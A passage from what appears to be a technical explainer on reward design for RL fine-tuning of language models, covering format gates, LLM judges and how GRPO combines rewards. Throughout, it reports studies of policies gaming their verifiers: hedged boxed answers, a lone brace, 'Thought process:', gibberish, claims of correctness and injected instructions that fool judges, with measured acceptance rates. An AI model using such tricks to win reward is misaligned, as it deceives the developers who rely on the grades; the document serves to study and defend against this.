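A policy can also write `\boxed{18 minutes or 180 minutes}`. There is one box and it isn't empty, so G3 returns 1 and the judge decides whether to accept the answer. A program can't reject every answer containing "or", because the correct solution of x² = 4 is "2 or −2".

Whether this pays depends on how lenient the judge is. Let p₁ be the probability that the policy's best guess is right, p₂ the probability that its second guess is right, and f the chance that the judge accepts a box holding both when one of them is right. If the judge always accepts a correct single answer and rejects boxes with no correct answer, the best guess alone earns p₁ on average. The hedge earns f(p₁ + p₂), so it pays when

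f > p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, the judge would have to accept more than 62.5% of such hedges. With two equally likely guesses the threshold is 50%, and with four equally likely guesses in the box it is 25%. Hedging is therefore most attractive on hard questions, where no guess is clearly the most likely to be correct. This conclusion comes from calculating the incentives, not from an observed case. A sensible precaution is to instruct the judge to return 0 unless every alternative in the box belongs to the correct answer.

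### Prose in the box

The box can hold something that isn't an answer, such as `\boxed{The answer is correct}`. This also passes G3, which only checks that the box isn't empty.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* reports the closest documented case, in which the judge received only the policy's extracted answer, not its reasoning. The policy still controlled that answer, and during training it learned to pass the trained judge with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish.

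When the reference answer is a number, a program can require the box to contain a number. This check would reject "{" and "The answer is correct", but a wrong number would still go to the judge. The check can't help when the right answer is a phrase, such as the eye drops in the medical exam question.

### When there is no box

Some programs send the judge the last stretch of text when they can't find a box. The judge can then credit correct answers that the policy didn't box, but it also sees whatever else the policy wrote there.

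In their training runs, Lyu and colleagues showed the judge the last non-empty box, falling back to the last 1,000 characters of the response if there was none. Before these runs, they planted 14 patterns without a box in the fine-tuning data, including "{" and "Thought process:". On hard problems, the policy exploited at least one of these patterns in 12 of 21 runs. The detectors ignored any response with a non-empty box, so all of these exploits went through the fallback.

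In three control runs without the planting, the policy exploited none of the patterns within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues also built an artificial judge that accepted every unboxed answer, and the policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. So a policy can learn to leave out the box when that is rewarded, but these runs don't show that an ordinary policy would soon learn to do so with an ordinary judge.

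A strict gate prevents this. Suppose the reasoning section contains "I need to find how long the pump takes", and the answer section contains only "Thought process:". With a fallback that searches the answer section, the judge compares "Thought process:" with the reference answer, "3 hours". One of the judges Lyu and colleagues tested accepted these words on 61% of problems, so with that judge the expected reward would be about 0.61. With the strict gate, G3 returns 0, R is 0, and the program doesn't need to call the judge.

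Requiring a boxed answer also blocks more patterns than a blacklist does. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues programmed the reward to reject the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. A box requirement would have blocked all 14 patterns.

But the policy can respond by writing `\boxed{Thought process:}`. All three gates then return 1, the judge receives the same words as before, and the expected reward is again about 0.61. Lyu and colleagues' detectors would have counted this output as an ordinary attempt, so their results can't show how often a policy would do this. It doesn't look difficult, since a policy trained with this gate already boxes nearly everything it submits.

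## The judge's yes-or-no verdict and its errors

Once an output passes all three gates, its reward depends only on J. Developers use a language model to produce J mainly because rule-based verifiers reject too many correct answers.

### Correct answers that rules reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* measured how often rule-based verifiers reject correct answers to problems from four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labelled each answer for correctness, and two people who labelled 1,000 of the answers largely agreed with it. The study then ran three popular rule-based verifiers on the outputs of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. The table shows the verifiers' recall on these datasets and, for comparison, on a fifth dataset, which contains general science questions.

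| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The study's headline figure is an average recall of 86% in mathematics. Verl's verifier, which mostly compares strings, has the same average. The other two verifiers can interpret LaTeX and average 92% and 93%. All three do worse on Skywork-OR1, which is harder than the other mathematics sets.

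Recall also falls as the model that writes the answers gets stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on two models that reason at length and was much higher on weaker models. According to the study, this happens because strong models solve complex problems whose answers the rules misjudge. One such problem is to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4). The model wrote the equivalent expression n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, and the rules rejected it.

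When the judge rejects correct answers, training can discourage correct solutions. Suppose all eight outputs in a group solve the pump problem, but two write "3 hours" and six write "180 minutes". A verifier that can't convert units rewards only the first two. Each of those two gets an advantage of 1.62 and each of the other six gets −0.54, so the update discourages six correct solutions. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and they had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

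Better settings can recover some of these answers. Another audit from the same review tested four configurations of common mathematics verifiers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Badly written rules can also accept wrong answers. One chain of checks accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

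### What the judge receives and returns

A few lines of code turn the judge's text into a number.

```python
def read_verdict(text):           # last verdict counts, none means 0
    found = re.findall(r"\\boxed\{([01])\}", text)
    return int(found[-1]) if found else 0

def J(question, reference, answer):
    if rules_match(answer, reference):
        return 1
    return read_verdict(ask_judge(question, reference, answer))
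```

`ask_judge` inserts its three inputs into the prompt and runs the model. For the pump, the inputs are the question about the tank, the reference answer "3 hours" and the policy's "180 minutes". Under the prompt in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the judge must put 1 in a box if the two answers are mathematically equivalent, and 0 if they aren't or if the policy's answer is nonsensical.

Most judges use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same input should get the same verdict every time. In the study, judges built on DeepSeek-R1's distilled models instead sampled tokens with some randomness to avoid repetitive text, so the same answer can pass on one call and fail on the next.

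Lyu and colleagues found that one judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, did not put its verdict in a box as instructed, but wrote its 0 or 1 between answer tags. `read_verdict` would count all of this judge's acceptances as rejections, so their parser accepts both forms. Like the code above, it uses the last verdict and treats a missing one as a rejection. With this default, some correct answers get no reward, but neither do outputs that confuse the judge so that it gives no verdict.

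Generative judges write an explanation before the verdict, while discriminative judges write only the verdict. xVerify, a family of language models that Chen and colleagues trained as judges, is discriminative. Lyu and colleagues limited xVerify to 16 tokens per verdict and the generative judges to 1,024 or 2,048.

### Rules first, then the judge

The second function, `J`, is a hybrid verifier that calls the judge only when the rules reject an answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested this design with Math-Verify as the rules and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify alone accepted 93.5% of the correct answers. Adding the judge raised this to 96.8%, but the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

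The small judge alone was much worse than the rules and accepted only 77.4% of the correct answers. The study attributes this to small models' tendency to overthink straightforward cases, which the hybrid does not send to the judge. The hybrid lengthened training by about a quarter, and the policy trained with it scored 2.3 points higher on average than one trained with rules alone.

However, the hybrid corrects only wrongful rejections. An output with no answer always fails the rules and goes to the judge, so the hybrid accepts it whenever the judge does.

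### Verdicts on ordinary answers

Good judges are very accurate on ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues compared judges with rule-based tools on 6,122 answers from many models to multiple-choice, mathematics, short-answer and classification questions. Math-Verify, a rule-based tool, was right on 86.7% of the mathematics answers but only 65.9% of the whole set, because it isn't built for the other question types. On the whole set, GPT-4o was right on 96.4% of answers, and the smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, was right on 96.9%.

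Asking GPT-4o to reason before giving its verdict made little difference to its accuracy, which rose to 97.0% on this set but fell from 96.2% to 95.9% on a second set from other benchmarks. It also raised the cost of grading the first set from $13.09 to $20.15.

In Gupta and Joshi's experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. They conclude that judges mostly err towards accepting, but there are exceptions, such as AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

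### Outputs that contain no answer

Accuracy figures like these come from judging genuine attempts at the problems. A policy in training can submit anything, so researchers have also tested judges on outputs that are clearly not attempts.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind *SATQuest*) tested judges with near-empty answers after one of their own training runs had collapsed into such outputs. They used ten strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the answer to every question in five test sets, which ranged from school arithmetic to open-ended general questions. The general-purpose judges received the question, the reference answer and the near-empty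 answer, and could reply only YES or NO. They were told to reply NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete. None of the ten strings answers anything, so every YES is a false positive.

The last column of the table covers Multi-subject RLVR, a set of 6,000 questions from many school and university subjects.

| Judge | Average over all strings and sets | Highest single rate | "Thought process:" on Multi-subject RLVR |
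|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 0.5% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 3.4% |

The acceptance rates behind these averages vary widely by string and dataset. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on Multi-subject RLVR but accepted it on 57.7% of the problems in MATH. General-Verifier, a model trained to judge answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems but never accepted a full stop on them. A developer who tests a judge with one string on one dataset could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is safe.

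A judge's accuracy on genuine answers doesn't show whether it can be gamed, either. On 500 genuine answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Strings other than the original ten also fool the judge. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to their three English phrases, and a few picked at random from the closest matches worked. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi describe a more aggressive search, which looked for tokens in the judge's own output distribution and pushed the false positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat that as an upper bound. More realistic tokens, appended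 to a response, fooled Llama-based judges 27.5 to 58% of the time and Qwen- and Gemma-based judges at most 23% of the time.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested how often the judge accepted adversarial answers to 471 mathematics problems. It used 13 types of adversarial answer and drew one of each type at random for each problem. Some types have no content, such as stray symbols or 1,000 random characters. Others claim that the answer is correct, with or without something that looks like an explanation. The rest include a ready-made verdict, give the judge instructions or imitate a system message.

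The results vary as much by model as by type. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted unsupported claims of correctness on 77.9% of problems and random characters on 5.5%. Averaged over all 13 types, it accepted 23.7%, compared with 6.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The gap also appears at 7 and 72 billion parameters, so specializing in mathematics seems to make a model a worse judge in this respect.

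In one published transcript, the judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, returned 1 (correct) when the policy had submitted only "{" and the reference answer was 0.3. The judge took the missing number from the reference answer, described the submission as the set {0.3}, and treated a set with one element as equivalent to that element.

### Newer judges

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues published an audit that uses the same 471 problems and includes two models released in 2026. They used one fixed string for each of 14 patterns, the 13 types above plus "Thought process:". They also measured the accuracy of most of the judges on 1,000 genuine responses, half of them correct.

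| Judge | Accuracy on genuine responses | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5% | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 13% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.7% | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | not measured | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | not measured | 0% | 1.5% |

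Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejects nearly every attack except a lone brace, which it accepts on more than five in six problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepts almost none of the attacks. Both models had the same prompt and decoding, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Lyu and colleagues turned off Qwen3.6's thinking mode, and it might do better with that mode on.

Qwen2.5-7B has the highest accuracy in the table on genuine responses but fails badly on both strings. *From Accuracy to Robustness* had found it fairly robust, with stray symbols succeeding only 8.3% of the time. But that figure averages several symbols, and the brace seems to be far more effective than the others. Such averages are a poor guide to risk, because a policy can exploit the judge with a single effective string.

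### Writing before the verdict

In the tests with 13 types of adversarial answers, the two xVerify models accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the answers on average, while the two specially trained generative judges accepted 7.7% and 18.8%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* offers two explanations. The policy's answer can steer the text that a generative judge writes before it decides, as the transcript with the brace shows. Training only on right-or-wrong decisions may also teach a model to ignore superficial features of the text.

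Zhao and colleagues' results help separate these explanations because they tested both formats, using judges with and without special training. The percentages are average acceptance rates for the ten near-empty answers.

| | Writes only the verdict | Writes before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Qwen2.5-7B 12.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% | Qwen2.5-7B 40.4%, Qwen2.5-72B 50.9% |
| Model trained to judge | Su and colleagues' judge 1.1% | General-Verifier 9.7%, Omni-Judge 14.3% |

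The judges that resist near-empty answers, xVerify and the one from Su and colleagues, combine training with a short output. A short output alone isn't enough, since Qwen2.5-72B wrote only YES or NO and still accepted two-thirds of the near-empty answers. Training alone isn't enough either. This comparison is only suggestive because the trained judges differ in their base models, prompts and training data.

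It is odd that Su and colleagues' judge avoided the weakness of Qwen2.5-72B, since that model produced its training labels. The reason is probably that the labelled outputs were real attempts at the problems, which Qwen2.5-72B judges reliably. Further training on examples of empty answers can make such a judge even more robust.

Asking general-purpose models to reason before giving a verdict, then taking a majority vote, does not reliably reduce their errors. Zhao and colleagues asked these models to think step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. This helped Qwen2.5-72B on general questions, where its error rate on Multi-subject RLVR fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. On GSM8K it made both Qwen models worse, and the 7B model's error rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Five samples from one model tend to share its mistakes, so voting removes few of them. Different models also make many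 of the same mistakes. A study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that the errors of nine frontier judges were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

### Judge size and the question in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges are often easier to fool. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the rate at which judges accepted near-empty answers rose from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but its verdicts on genuine answers barely agreed with those of people, so it was useless as a judge.

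*From Accuracy to Robustness* found that larger judges are usually harder to fool. Averaged over the paper's 13 types of attack, Qwen2.5-7B was fooled 3.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 1.2%. One exception was Qwen2.5-32B, which accepted unsupported claims of correctness on 16.6% of problems, while the 14B and 72B models accepted none.

Both studies tested the same Qwen models, so the disagreement must come from the tests. One difference is that Zhao and colleagues included the question in the prompt, while the other study left it out for general-purpose judges. This could matter because a judge needs the question to solve the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes did so, then compared the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's. In the pump example, such a judge would divide 7,200 by 40, see that 180 minutes equals the reference answer of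 3 hours, and return YES, even if the policy had written only "Thought process:". A large model is more likely to solve the problem correctly, and so to make this mistake.

They tested this by removing the question. Each rate below is an average over all the strings or types in that test.

| Test | Question in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-empty answers, GSM8K | yes | 12.8% | 87.6% |
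| Near-empty answers, GSM8K | no | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Near-empty answers, MATH | yes | 22.1% | 78.7% |
| Near-empty answers, MATH | no | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Near-empty answers, NaturalReasoning | yes | 15.2% | 62.3% |
| Near-empty answers, NaturalReasoning | no | 2.3% | 50.1% |
| 13 adversarial types, mathematics | no | 3.7% | 1.2% |

On both mathematics sets, the larger model is far worse with the question and slightly better without it, which is the order that *From Accuracy to Robustness* found. Including the question in the prompt therefore probably explains most of the conflict in mathematics. This is an inference from two separate studies, since neither ran the 13 types on these two models with the question included. The explanation also doesn't extend to NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, where the 72B model still accepted half of the near-empty answers without seeing the question.

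Removing the question doesn't make a judge safe either. The audit by Lyu and colleagues withheld the question from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and both accepted the lone brace on most problems. A judge that fills in a missing answer from the reference answer, as in the transcript above, can make that error without the question. The output format may also matter for Qwen2.5-7B. It accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems in that audit, where it could write before deciding, but on only 12.1% of MATH problems when Zhao and colleagues withheld the question and allowed only YES or NO.

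Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the judge's prompt for mathematics, but warn that answers to general questions often can't be judged without it. Even in mathematics, a judge that doesn't see the question may reject correct answers whose unit is missing from the box. Their comparison measures only false positives, so it doesn't show how many correct answers such a judge would reject.

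## Multiplying, adding or conditioning the checks

The three gates and the judge give each output four results, but GRPO needs a single number. Below, G is the product of the three gates, so it is 1 only if all of them return 1. J is still the judge's verdict.

```python
def product(G, J):
    return G * J

def weighted_sum(G, J, a, b):
    return a * G + b * J

def conditioned(G, J, a, b, t=1):    # form counts only if the verdict reaches t
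    return b * J + (a * G if J >= t else 0)
```

Under the product, only a correct answer in the right form earns anything. Under the sum, the right form earns a and a correct answer earns b, each regardless of the other. DeepSeek-R1's reward was a sum with equal weights. Conditioning grants one reward only if another reaches a threshold t. In the code above, a wrong answer earns nothing, a correct answer in the wrong form earns b, and a correct answer in the right form earns a + b. A developer can also reverse the condition and reward correctness only if the form is right, which is equivalent to the product if nothing else earns a reward.

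The usual objection to adding a format score is that models learn format more easily than correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a model that earned its format points while failing the problems. The recommended fix is to multiply by the format score instead, so that a well-formatted wrong answer scores about as low as a badly formatted one.

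### Published rewards

Many published rewards mix these formulas. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, describes one that combines a gate with a small bonus. An output gets 0 if its reasoning tags are wrong or if a mathematics answer has no box, and the program doesn't grade it further. If the form is right, the output gets 0.1, and a rule-based verifier adds 0.9 for a correct answer. In the notation used here, with the verifier in place of the judge,

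R = G × (0.1 + 0.9J)

An output can also gain 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are in one language, and lose up to 0.1 if it runs close to the length limit.

Other developers penalize malformed output. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-o1*, trained a model to identify the types of 8 to 15 human cells at a time from their most active genes. Malformed output gets −1. Well-formed output gets 1 if every cell is labeled correctly and 0 otherwise, so the correctness part is a product over the cells. *General-Reasoner* (2025) gives −0.5 when the program can't extract an answer. A verified answer gets 1, minus up to 0.5 if its length differs from the reference answer's.

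In GRPO, a penalty for bad form has the same effect as an equal bonus for good form. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding 1 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Cell-o1's rewards of −1, 0 and 1 are therefore equivalent to 0, 1 and 2, and a well-formed wrong answer scores halfway between a malformed answer and a correct one.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers write the formula themselves. *Graders* describes a "multigrader" that combines the scores of several graders with arithmetic operations and functions such as min and max. With graders named `form` and `judge`, `form * judge` multiplies the scores and `(form + judge) / 2` adds them with equal weight. When each score is either 0 or 1, `min(form, judge)` equals the product, but the two can differ for scores in between. For example, two scores of 0.8 have a product of 0.64 and a minimum of 0.8.

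The documentation recommends multigraders for cases where several things must be true at once. Yet its example averages the scores for a name and an email address, so an output with the wrong email address can still score up to 0.5. Multiplying the scores would give that output zero. The documentation also recommends smooth scores over pass/fail ones, because gradual changes help the optimizer. Gates make the score change abruptly, which causes problems with weak models.

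OpenAI is withdrawing these tools. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals platform, and the graders documented for evaluations will shut down with it. Existing active customers can start fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

### A group of eight outputs

Suppose the policy attempts the pump question eight times and the judge makes no mistakes. Two outputs are well formed and correct. One is correct but repeats a tag, so its G is 0. Three are well formed but wrong, and two are malformed and wrong.

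Multiplying the checks gives two rewards of 1 and six of 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25² = 1.5. Dividing by 7 (one less than the group size) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.463. The two successes get an advantage of 0.75 / 0.463 = 1.62, and the other six get −0.25 / 0.463 = −0.54.

Under the sum with a = b = 1, the rewards are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 1, the squared distances from the mean add up to 4, and the standard deviation is 0.756. The advantages are 1.32 for a reward of 2, 0 for a reward of 1, and −1.32 for a reward of 0.

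The table adds the conditioned reward, also with a = b = 1. Each cell gives the reward and then the advantage.

| Outputs | Product | Sum | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 well formed, correct | 1 (+1.62) | 2 (+1.32) | 2 (+1.50) |
| 1 malformed, correct | 0 (−0.54) | 1 (0) | 1 (+0.41) |
| 3 well formed, wrong | 0 (−0.54) | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.68) |
| 2 malformed, wrong | 0 (−0.54) | 0 (−1.32) | 0 (−0.68) |

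The sum doesn't discourage the three well-formed wrong answers, and it gives them the same reward as the correct answer with a repeated tag. The product discourages the wrong answers and that correct answer equally. Only conditioning ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it requires the program to find and grade answers in malformed outputs, which is easy with a repeated tag and harder with a missing box.

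### When every output is well formed

If all eight outputs pass the gates, G is 1 throughout. The product is then J, the sum is a + bJ, and the sum's advantage is

Aᵢ = (a + bJᵢ − a − b × mean(J)) / (b × std(J)) = (Jᵢ − mean(J)) / std(J)

The bonus a disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the weight b cancels in the division. The two rewards therefore give identical advantages. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the match very slightly inexact.)

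*Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) uses the same algebra to show that an extra bonus for correct answers leaves the normalized advantages unchanged if accuracy is 1 or 0 and every output in the group gets the same format reward. If the format reward varies between outputs, the bonus may change the advantages.

Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran into this cancellation in *Video-ToC*, where they trained a model to answer questions about videos and wanted correct answers to count for more when the question required reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning a question required, they had a model answer it several times without reasoning. A correct answer in training then received a reward of 1 if all those attempts had failed and about 0.37 if all had succeeded. But within a group the reward is either that value or 0, and their derivation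 shows that the value drops out of the advantage, so they had to multiply the advantage by the value after normalization.

### When every answer is wrong

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small format bonuses large, as it did with the tag weights in *SATQuest*. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but one is well formed and earns 0.1 for it. The mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.0354, so the well-formed answer gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.0354 = 2.47. A lone correct answer among seven failures would get the same advantage if the checks were multiplied.

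The product gives all eight outputs 0 here, so this group has no effect on training. The sum pushes the policy strongly towards correct format, which may be useful early in training. It can be a fault later, when the policy gets full-strength updates for format alone on problems it can't solve.

*Magistral* avoids most of this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then normalizes the results across a minibatch, the larger set of outputs that the optimizer processes together. In the all-wrong group above, the well-formed output is 0.0875 above the mean before this second step. In a well-formed group with one correct answer, the correct output gets 1.0 and the others 0.1, so the correct output is 0.7875 above the mean. The second step treats both outputs the same way, so the correct one still ends up nine times as far above the mean as the well-formed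 wrong one from the first group. The protection is weaker at the start of training, because in a minibatch with no correct answers, the 0.1 would again be the main source of variation.

Another option is to add the bonus after the normalization. *ExTra* (2026) does this with a bonus for novel solutions, which only correct answers can earn:

final advantage = GRPO advantage + γ × bonus

A bonus added this way keeps the size the developer chose. It can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one, and it is 0 when every answer in the group is wrong. When every answer is correct, only the bonus distinguishes them. *ExTra* uses this construction for novelty, but it should also work for form.

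Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies errors in the scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise. When the outputs in a group differ little in true quality, noise makes up most of the standard deviation, and normalization scales it up to the size of a real difference. In the paper's experiments with a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the outputs. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. Multiplying the checks doesn't remove the noise a judge adds when it wrongly accepts one output in a group where all are wrong. That output still gets a normalized score of 2.47. This matters most on hard prompts, where such groups are common.

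### What the product guarantees

Under the product, a bad output earns the reward only if it passes the gates and the judge then accepts it:

P(reward) = P(gates pass) × P(judge accepts, given that the gates pass)

When an answer must pass both the format gates and the judge to earn a reward, the share of wrong answers rewarded is the share that pass the gates multiplied by the judge's false-acceptance rate among those that pass. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 wrong answers, of which 100 pass the gates, and the judge would accept 50 of the 1,000. Multiplying 10% by the judge's overall rate of 5% gives 0.5%. But if 40 of the 50 accepted answers also pass the gates, the true share is 10% × 40% = 4%, eight times as high. A developer therefore has to measure the judge's errors on outputs that have already passed the gates.

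A gate helps only against exploits that fail the format check. The words "Thought process:" get no reward without a box, but once the policy boxes them, only the judge can reject them. With the judge that accepted them on 61% of problems, their expected reward would be 0.61 out of 1 under the product and an even larger share of the maximum, 1.61 out of 2, under a sum with a = b = 1.

The protection also weakens during training. As the policy learns the required format, almost all of its outputs, including bad ones, eventually pass the gates. The chance that a bad output earns a reward is then about the chance that the judge wrongly approves it.

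### Graded scores behind a gate

A multiplied gate doesn't guarantee that only correct outputs earn a reward, because the expression behind it can itself be a sum. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Credit the Right Box*, trained a model to mark objects in images with boxes, here meaning rectangles around the objects. Their reward is

R = F × (4 + 1.5N + V)

F is 1 only if the output passes every structural check, N is 1 if the output doesn't repeat itself, and V is the score for the boxes, from 0 to 4. A well-formed output whose boxes score 0 still gets 5.5 of a possible 9.5. Han and colleagues include the constant 4 so that any malformed output gets a strongly negative advantage.

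The constant has a side effect. Suppose four outputs in a group have good boxes (V = 3), three have poor ones (V = 0.5), one is malformed, and none repeats itself.

| Outputs | Advantage if R = F × V | Advantage with Han and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with good boxes | +0.93 | +0.69 |
| 3 with poor boxes | −0.84 | −0.17 |
| 1 malformed | −1.19 | −2.24 |

The fixed rewards nearly double the penalty for malformed outputs, but they halve the gap between good and poor boxes. In groups without malformed outputs, the fixed rewards cancel out and the gap returns to its normal size.

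This happens because the reward with the largest spread dominates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards, one of which accounts for about 81% of the squared denominator. Widening that reward's spread shrinks an output's advantage even if the output's total reward stays the same distance above the group's average.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares adding a graded score to the reward with multiplying the reward by it, using a score S that favours short outputs. If a developer adds λS to the reward R, the difference between an output's S and the group's average is weighted by a fixed λ, whether or not the answer is right. If the developer multiplies R by S, the weight is R. R is 0 for a wrong answer, so shortening it gains nothing. The pressure to be short is therefore weak while the model rarely answers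 correctly, and grows as the model improves.

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies correctness by efficiency, as DeepSeekMath-V2 had multiplied its scores. The model reasons in up to five rounds and summarizes its progress after each one. If it uses n rounds, the efficiency factor is 1 − ((n − 1) / 5)². A correct answer therefore earns 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five, while a wrong answer earns 0.

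They expected this to stop the model from cutting its reasoning short at the expense of accuracy, but it only partly worked. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the efficiency factor cut the average output from about 20,000 to 10,700 tokens, and average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 54.0% to 50.6%. Steeper factors did worse. With a linear factor, which gives 0.6 for three rounds and 0.2 for five, the number of rounds fell quickly and accuracy collapsed near the end of training.

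One likely reason is that the reward still favors brevity when every answer in a group is correct. If all eight outputs are correct and differ only in the number of rounds, GRPO turns even a small difference in reward into full-sized advantages. The policy may then use fewer rounds on harder questions too. A gate that returns only 1 or 0 doesn't create this pressure, because all correct outputs that pass it get the same reward.

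### Summed rewards in GDPO

The most thorough experiments on combining rewards come from the chipmaker Nvidia. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) begins with a small example in which two outputs each receive two rewards of 0 or 1, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. Whenever the totals differ, GRPO gives the outputs advantages of +0.71 and −0.71. Totals of 2 and 0 therefore get the same advantages as totals of 1 and 0, although with 2 and 0 the better output passed both checks and the worse one passed neither.

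The alternative, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately, adds the results and then normalizes the sum across the batch. Before the batch normalization, two responses with total rewards of 1 and 0 still get advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 2 and 0 give ±1.41.

Liu and colleagues also point to groups in which GRPO doesn't distinguish between outputs. Three outputs with rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one objective and (0, 0, 1) for the other all have a total of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0. They say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights it doesn't, because the normalized rewards of (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) cancel. If the objectives are correctness and form, two correct but malformed answers and one well-formed wrong answer still get the same advantage, because normalizing the rewards separately doesn't give either objective priority.

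Multiplying the checks leaves only one reward to normalize, so this kind of collapse can't occur. But the product discards similar information earlier, because an output that fails one check scores 0, the same as an output that fails all of them.

In the first experiment, models learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

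| Training | Accuracy | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is modest, and for the 3-billion-parameter model it shrinks to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format compliance. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation had a more striking result. The change stops GRPO from inflating small bonuses, but format compliance was 0%. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The reward scales may also have contributed, because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward and nothing compensates for that without the division.

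### Weights and conditions

If the format reward is too easy to earn, the obvious response is to reduce its weight. Liu and colleagues tested this with a length reward, which is also easy to earn. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens.

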